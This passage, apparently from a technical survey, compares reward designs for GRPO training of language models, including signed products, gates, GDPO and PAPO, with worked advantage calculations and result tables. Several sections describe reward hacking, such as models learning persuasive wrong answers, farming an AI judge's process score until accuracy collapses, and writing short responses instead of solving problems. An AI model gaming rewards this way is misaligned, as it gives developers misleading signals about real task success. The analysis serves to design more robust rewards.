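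Suppose half of all attempts are sound, and the judge gives a high rating to 90% of sound attempts and 10% of unsound ones. With invented failure rates, Bayes' rule gives the share of highly rated failures that are actually sound:

| Task | Sound attempts that fail | Unsound attempts that fail | Highly rated failures that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock picking | 48% | 52% | 89% |
| Policy decisions | 5% | 40% | 53% |
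| Mathematics with a reliable checker | 1% | 40% | 18% |

The same judge is much less reliable after a failure in mathematics than after a loss on the stock market. Softening the penalty mostly helps sound reasoning in the first row, but in the last row it mostly helps unsound reasoning that the judge rated too highly. Training would make this worse, because a model that gets more reward for persuasive wrong answers will produce more of them.

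Each rule therefore suits the task it came from. AdaGuard's outcomes do contain some noise. A human reviewer agreed with the automated evaluator on whether the final decision was acceptable in 92.7% of the 82 samples of generated reasoning they checked. Some decisions scored as wrong may therefore be right, but luck affects these outcomes far less than it affects ten-day stock returns.

If luck dominates, though, it is hard to see why the stock-picking rule should count quality more after a large price movement than after a small one. A fixed bonus for quality would fit Sun and colleagues' own account of the noise better. In their Chinese test, adding the quality score did about as well as the asymmetric rule, so those results give no strong reason to prefer the multiplier.

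*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) proposes penalising only the faulty part of a failed solution. In a group with one right solution and three wrong ones, each wrong solution has a normalised outcome reward of −0.58. Its faulty thoughts receive −0.58 and its other thoughts receive 0.58. Sound thoughts can then earn credit without reducing the penalty for the error. But the judge has to locate the error, which is harder than rating the solution as a whole. Also, if every solution fails, the normalised reward is zero and the method provides no guidance.

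### Normalising each score separately

The repairs so far change how the reward depends on quality, while another group of methods changes the point at which GRPO normalises the scores. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness of adding scores before normalising them. Suppose two attempts can each earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the first attempt earns nothing, GRPO gives the second the same advantage whether it earns one point or two.

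GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, takes three steps:

1. For each score separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Add the resulting advantages, with weights if some scores matter more.
3. Normalise the totals across the whole training batch, so that adding more scores does not make the updates larger.

In the example, an attempt that earns both points now gets twice the advantage of one that earns a single point. The batch step doesn't change any signs, because the advantages in every group already average zero.

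On a tool-calling task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy and produced no correctly formatted outputs. The correctness score in this task ranges from −3 to 3, but its negative values cause no problem because GDPO adds the scores instead of multiplying them.

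Adding the scores avoids the reversal, as it does in an ordinary sum, and normalising them separately does not contribute to this. If one of the scores is itself a signed product, normalising it separately keeps its ranking, so careless failures still come out ahead of careful ones. AdaGuard, for example, uses GDPO to combine its scores for format, correctness and the choice to reason, but its quality multiplier is inside the correctness score, so it still needs the clamps. Kazemi Rad and colleagues and *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, both use GDPO to stop the score that varies most from dominating the others.

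Normalizing outcome and process scores separately can even make the process score easier to exploit. Suppose a group has one right answer with a process score of 0.5 and three wrong answers with process scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the separate advantages are added with equal weights, the right answer gets 1.73 and the wrong ones get 0.84, −0.58 and −1.99. The wrong answer with the 0.9 process score therefore has a clearly positive advantage. Its advantage would have been slightly negative, at −0.11, if the developer had added half the process score to an outcome of 1 or 0 and used ordinary GRPO.

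In mathematics, Liu and colleagues combined correctness with a reward for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens. They also tested a gate that gives the length reward only to right answers. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
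| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the sum, both methods lowered accuracy below its starting level, because the model could learn to write short responses much more easily than to solve harder problems. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Accuracy rose above its starting level only when Liu and colleagues combined separate normalisation with the gate.

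### Comparing quality only among right answers

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, build the gate into the normalisation. Process-aware policy optimization, or PAPO, also has three steps:

1. Score every answer 1 or 0 for correctness and compute the usual GRPO advantage.
2. Have an AI judge score the right answers 0, 0.5 or 1 for their reasoning, and normalise these scores among the right answers only. Wrong answers get 0 at this step, and so does a right answer if it is the only one.
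3. Add the two advantages.

This removes the reversal because the process score of a wrong answer is never used. Recoding failure from 0 to −1 changes nothing, because the correctness scores are normalised separately. PAPO improved results by 5.9 percentage points when Tan and colleagues added it to GRPO-LEAD, which already penalises wrong answers explicitly.

The main ablation used a 7-billion-parameter model. The product in this table scores failures as 0, and "whole group" means that step 2 includes the wrong answers with a process score of 0.

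| Reward | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.3% | 80.2% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Product | 46.7% | 80.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% |
| Whole group | 49.6% | 81.2% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| PAPO | 51.3% | 82.3% | 15.8% | 13.1% |

Across five models and six benchmarks, PAPO beat training on correctness alone in 28 of 30 comparisons. Training on the process score alone collapsed, with responses growing longer as the judge's scores approached the maximum and accuracy on OlympiadBench falling from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps. Replacing the judge's scores with random ones gave worse results than ordinary GRPO, so the gain depends on a meaningful process score. On 332 correct answers, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 94.6% of the time.

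The product never reversed the incentive in this experiment, but it still did no better than correctness alone. Tan and colleagues attribute this partly to groups in which every answer is right, where they expect the product to provide almost no signal. However, in such a group the product equals the process score, and GRPO gives the same advantages as PAPO. The difference between the two methods must begin in mixed groups. If two answers are right, with process scores of 1 and 0.5, and two are wrong, the product gives the right answers advantages of 1.51 and 0.30, while PAPO gives them 2 and 0, which separates good reasoning from mediocre reasoning more sharply.

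This method can separate correct answers too sharply. Suppose six of eight answers are right, and the judge gives five of them a 1 and the sixth a 0.5, which means largely correct with minor issues. The sixth answer gets an advantage of −1.66, almost as low as the −1.73 of the wrong answers. Multiplying the outcome reward by the process score would have given it −0.44. QGLAS, the method of Weng and colleagues, prevents adjustments for response length from causing this kind of sign reversal.

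PROGRS centres the process scores of wrong answers only, which is nearly the opposite of what PAPO does. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues report that also centring the scores of right answers reduced performance in preliminary experiments, because it narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers. PAPO centres the scores of right answers and still performs well, but the two methods used different judges and scales, and nobody has compared them directly.

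### The repairs side by side

The table shows how each reward changes as the quality of the work improves, after a success and after a failure. The first row shows the plain signed product for comparison. The QGLAS row uses length instead of quality.

| Reward | Better work after success | Better work after failure | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed product | Rewarded | Penalised | Teaches carelessness where failure is likely |
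| Product with failures scored 0 | Rewarded | No effect | The model can trade accuracy for polish |
| Product with a sigmoid of a learned score | Rewarded | Rewarded, usually less | Compresses differences between good responses |
| Sum | Rewarded | Rewarded equally | The model can farm quality without succeeding |
| PROGRS, from Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | Rewarded | Rewarded relative to other failures | Reinforces fluent errors when every attempt fails |
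| Hard gate with a fixed payment for success | Rewarded | No effect | Gives no guidance on the hardest prompts |
| Soft gate | Rewarded | Rewarded less | GRPO restores full strength when every attempt fails |
| Asymmetric rule of Sun and colleagues | Rewarded in proportion to the gain | Rewarded in proportion to the loss | Favours large swings and softens penalties for persuasive errors |
| AdaGuard, from Kazemi Rad and colleagues | Rewarded, up to the midpoint if reasoning was unnecessary | Rewarded up to the midpoint | Little incentive for excellent reasoning; no test of the clamps |
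| GDPO, from Liu and colleagues | Rewarded | Rewarded equally | Can favour polished failures; keeps any reversal inside a score |
| PAPO, from Tan and colleagues | Rewarded relative to other successes | No effect | Can discourage right answers with minor flaws |
| QGLAS, from Weng and colleagues | Brevity rewarded if the advantage is positive | No effect | Reinforces any errors in the quality score |
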